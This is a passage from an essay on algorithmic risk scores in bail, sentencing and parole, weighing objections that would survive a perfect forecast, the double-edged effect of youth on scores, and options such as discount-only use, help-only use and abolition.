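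A tool can predict that someone who missed one court date may miss another, but its score doesn't identify the cause or what might help. The Appeal points out that most people who miss court aren't running away. They may have forgotten, be homeless or have nobody to look after their children. A text message or a babysitter might bring them to court.

Defenders can reply that a county with 100 places in a programme and 1,000 defendants needs some way to choose. It does, but the people at highest risk are not always those the programme helps most, a problem that Imai and colleagues' triage score addresses. Finding out whom the programme helps requires an experiment, such as offering places at random and comparing results. An agency could run one without telling a judge anyone's score.

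### If every forecast came true

Many complaints about risk scores concern their mistakes. Imagining a tool that makes none helps show what else is wrong with them. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, it would flag exactly the 300 whom police later rearrest. The arguments that judges predict anyway and that better ranking could greatly reduce jail populations would then be very strong for bail decisions, but perfect accuracy would affect the objections differently.

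| Objection | What would remain with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|
| Punishment should answer to what a person did | All of it. The person still hasn't committed the predicted crime. |
| Courts should judge people as individuals | Part of it. The forecast would be right about this person, but the court would still treat his future choices as settled. |
| Scoring circumstances penalises them | Part of it. No harmless poor person would be flagged, but hardship could still lead to a longer sentence. |
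| Prediction extends past injustice | Much of it. A perfect forecast of arrests would also perfectly forecast uneven policing. |
| Nobody answers for the decision | Most of it. A correct result can still come without an explanation from someone responsible. |
| Forecasting displaces help | All of it. Knowing who will offend doesn't show what would stop them. |

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks perfect prediction could even make matters worse. He told the science news site Massive that it could make locking up high-risk people look more legitimate and make the people detained seem "more truly deserving of that punishment".

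The result of the test also depends heavily on the harm. Sabera considers whether a time traveler should kill the young Hitler, and answers that the state may not punish or incapacitate a person solely because of possible future harm, however grave. But if a defendant were certain to kill someone next week, and the only choices were to hold him until then or let the victim die, most people would hold him. This shows only that the right to be free of such treatment can be overridden when a grave harm is certain. None of the tools described here comes near certainty, and most of the arrests they predict are for something much less serious than murder.

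Even a perfect forecast of a crime is useful to a court only if the court can change the outcome. If the crime will happen whatever anyone does, detention can't prevent it. When action could prevent the crime, the court can try offering help instead of detention, so it has to ask which intervention would do the least harm.

### A defendant of 19

Youth is the hardest case because it raises a person's predicted risk but also makes them less blameworthy, and courts often treat it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, found that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. On the PSA's scale for new arrests, being 22 or younger adds as many points as three prior violent convictions.

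Suppose a 19-year-old man breaks into a closed shop and steals a till. He has one previous conviction, for theft. A tool estimates his risk of rearrest within two years at 45%. It would estimate the risk at 25% for a 35-year-old with the same record. The court labels anyone above 40% high risk.

At a young defendant's bail hearing, the judge isn't yet deciding how much he is to blame, so the conflict between blame and risk mostly disappears. His age is a legitimate part of estimating his risk. That doesn't mean the judge should detain him, since he could lose his first job if he spends a few months in jail. A judge worried that he will miss hearings could start with reminders and a call to his mother.

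At sentencing, the judge starts from 24 months, the usual sentence for this burglary, and takes off six because the defendant is young. The judge then sees "high risk" and adds nine, so the defendant gets 27 months. A 35-year-old who committed the same crime with the same record gets 24. The defendant's youth has added three months to his sentence, although the judge believes it shortened it.

A defendant can get a longer sentence for being young without anyone intending it if the report doesn't show how much of his risk score comes from age. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) recommends openness and training so that judges can weigh both effects of age. A simple version of the report would print his score at his actual age (45%) beside his score at 35 (25%). The judge could then see that only his age puts him above the cut-off, and decline to add the nine months.

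The extra time would add little to public safety. If the arrests were spread evenly over two years, holding 100 such men for nine more months would prevent about 17 arrests in that period, and the men would spend a combined 75 more years in prison. Some of those arrests would only be delayed until the men got out, and the extra time in prison might lead to others.

Slobogin makes the best case for counting a defendant's youth against him. He argues that retributivists can't object that youth is a mere status, because they use it themselves. Von Hirsch has proposed a discount for all young offenders, and every discount for the young leaves older people with relatively harsher sentences. But the discount is at least about the crime, since a 19-year-old may have had less self-control when he broke into the shop, while the nine months for risk have no such connection to the burglary. The discount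 also leaves the older man with no more punishment than he deserves.

Removing age from the tool would be unfair in a different way, because the formula would overstate the risk of a 60-year-old with a long record, who may be among the safest people in prison. A court worried about punishing people for being young could let age lower a score but never raise it above the figure for, say, a 35-year-old. Young people's scores would then understate their risk, which is acceptable if the court uses the scores only to set punishment.

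A young defendant may be 21 and less impulsive by the time he reaches a parole hearing, so the board should recalculate his risk score and consider what he has done since the first one. The old score would still count his earlier age against him. If job training or counselling is available, his youth is a good reason to give him priority.

Stevenson and Slobogin note that mental illness, substance abuse and poverty, like youth, can make offenders less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend. Addiction is perhaps the clearest example. It may make a theft less blameworthy and another theft more likely, and treatment might reduce that risk without extra punishment.

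### Using scores only to reduce punishment

Some of these objections are much weaker if a score can only help the person being scored. A low score could lead to release, a shorter sentence or an earlier parole hearing, while a high score would change nothing, so nobody would receive extra punishment for a crime he hadn't committed.

A rule that lets courts use risk scores to shorten sentences but not lengthen them works only if the ordinary sentence stays the same. Suppose 100 people would each get 24 months, a total of 2,400 months. A court then gives the 50 with low scores 12 months each, and the total falls to 1,800. A few years later, the legislature raises the ordinary sentence to 36 months, reasoning that people with low scores will still get 12. The total returns to 2,400, and the 50 people with higher scores each serve an extra year, even though no judge added time for risk.

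A discount can also favour people who already have advantages. Older defendants with steady jobs will tend to qualify, while an unemployed 19-year-old will not, even if he is less to blame. He is no worse off than under the old system, but when an equally guilty man goes home early, he may feel that the court has punished him for being young and poor. People who think courts should above all treat equal guilt equally will reject this position, but those who mainly want fewer people in prison will probably accept it.

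Slobogin's scheme does more than reduce sentences. Most people leave prison after the minimum term, but a high risk of violence can keep someone there up to the maximum. The scheme would improve on many American sentencing laws if legislatures set low maximums. In a state with very long ones, a prediction could add many years to someone's time in prison.

### Using scores only to offer help

The Appeal reports that even some people who worry about bias see promise in using risk assessments to guide treatment and access to services. False positives do less harm in this use, because a person wrongly labelled high risk is offered help he may not need. Most of the moral objections to scoring people on their circumstances also disappear.

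Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka imagine COMPAS redesigned around several ideas of justice. A version based on individual need would start from what detention interrupts, such as a person's ability to earn a living, keep a home and maintain relationships. A court might learn more from this information than from a risk score between 1 and 10.

The weakness of this position is that scores produced for one purpose can be used for another, as happened when Louisiana turned TIGER from a treatment tool into a bar to parole. Help can also become punishment if missing an appointment sends someone back to jail. A legislature that wants scores used only to guide help should prohibit judges, prosecutors and parole boards from seeing them and let people refuse the help without penalty.

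Sabera would restrict algorithms to finding the causes of crime and informing long-term policy. For example, a state that learned that young people who lose their housing are more likely to be arrested could pay for more housing, without scoring anyone's risk. This avoids nearly every objection based on individual rights, but it doesn't help a judge who has to make a bail decision.

### Abolishing scores

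Abolitionists want courts to stop using these tools altogether. The article in Massive argues that true equality for marginalised people requires this. The argument is most convincing at sentencing, where courts can manage without forecasts. They can base punishment on the seriousness of the offence and how much the offender is to blame, and leave prevention to services and supervision.

If courts stop using risk scores at bail, judges will still make predictions, but nobody will be able to inspect them. Courts may also go back to relying more on cash bail, which Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka describe as an existing market in liberty before trial. Cash bail lets rich defendants buy their release however dangerous they are, while poor defendants who pose no danger may stay in jail. People who want to abolish scores at bail therefore need to change the grounds for detention as well. A state could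 release everyone charged with minor offences and allow detention for serious ones only after a hearing at which the prosecutor proves a specific threat, such as a plan to flee or an attempt to find the victim. Judges would still make some predictions at those hearings, but about far fewer people and based on what each had done.
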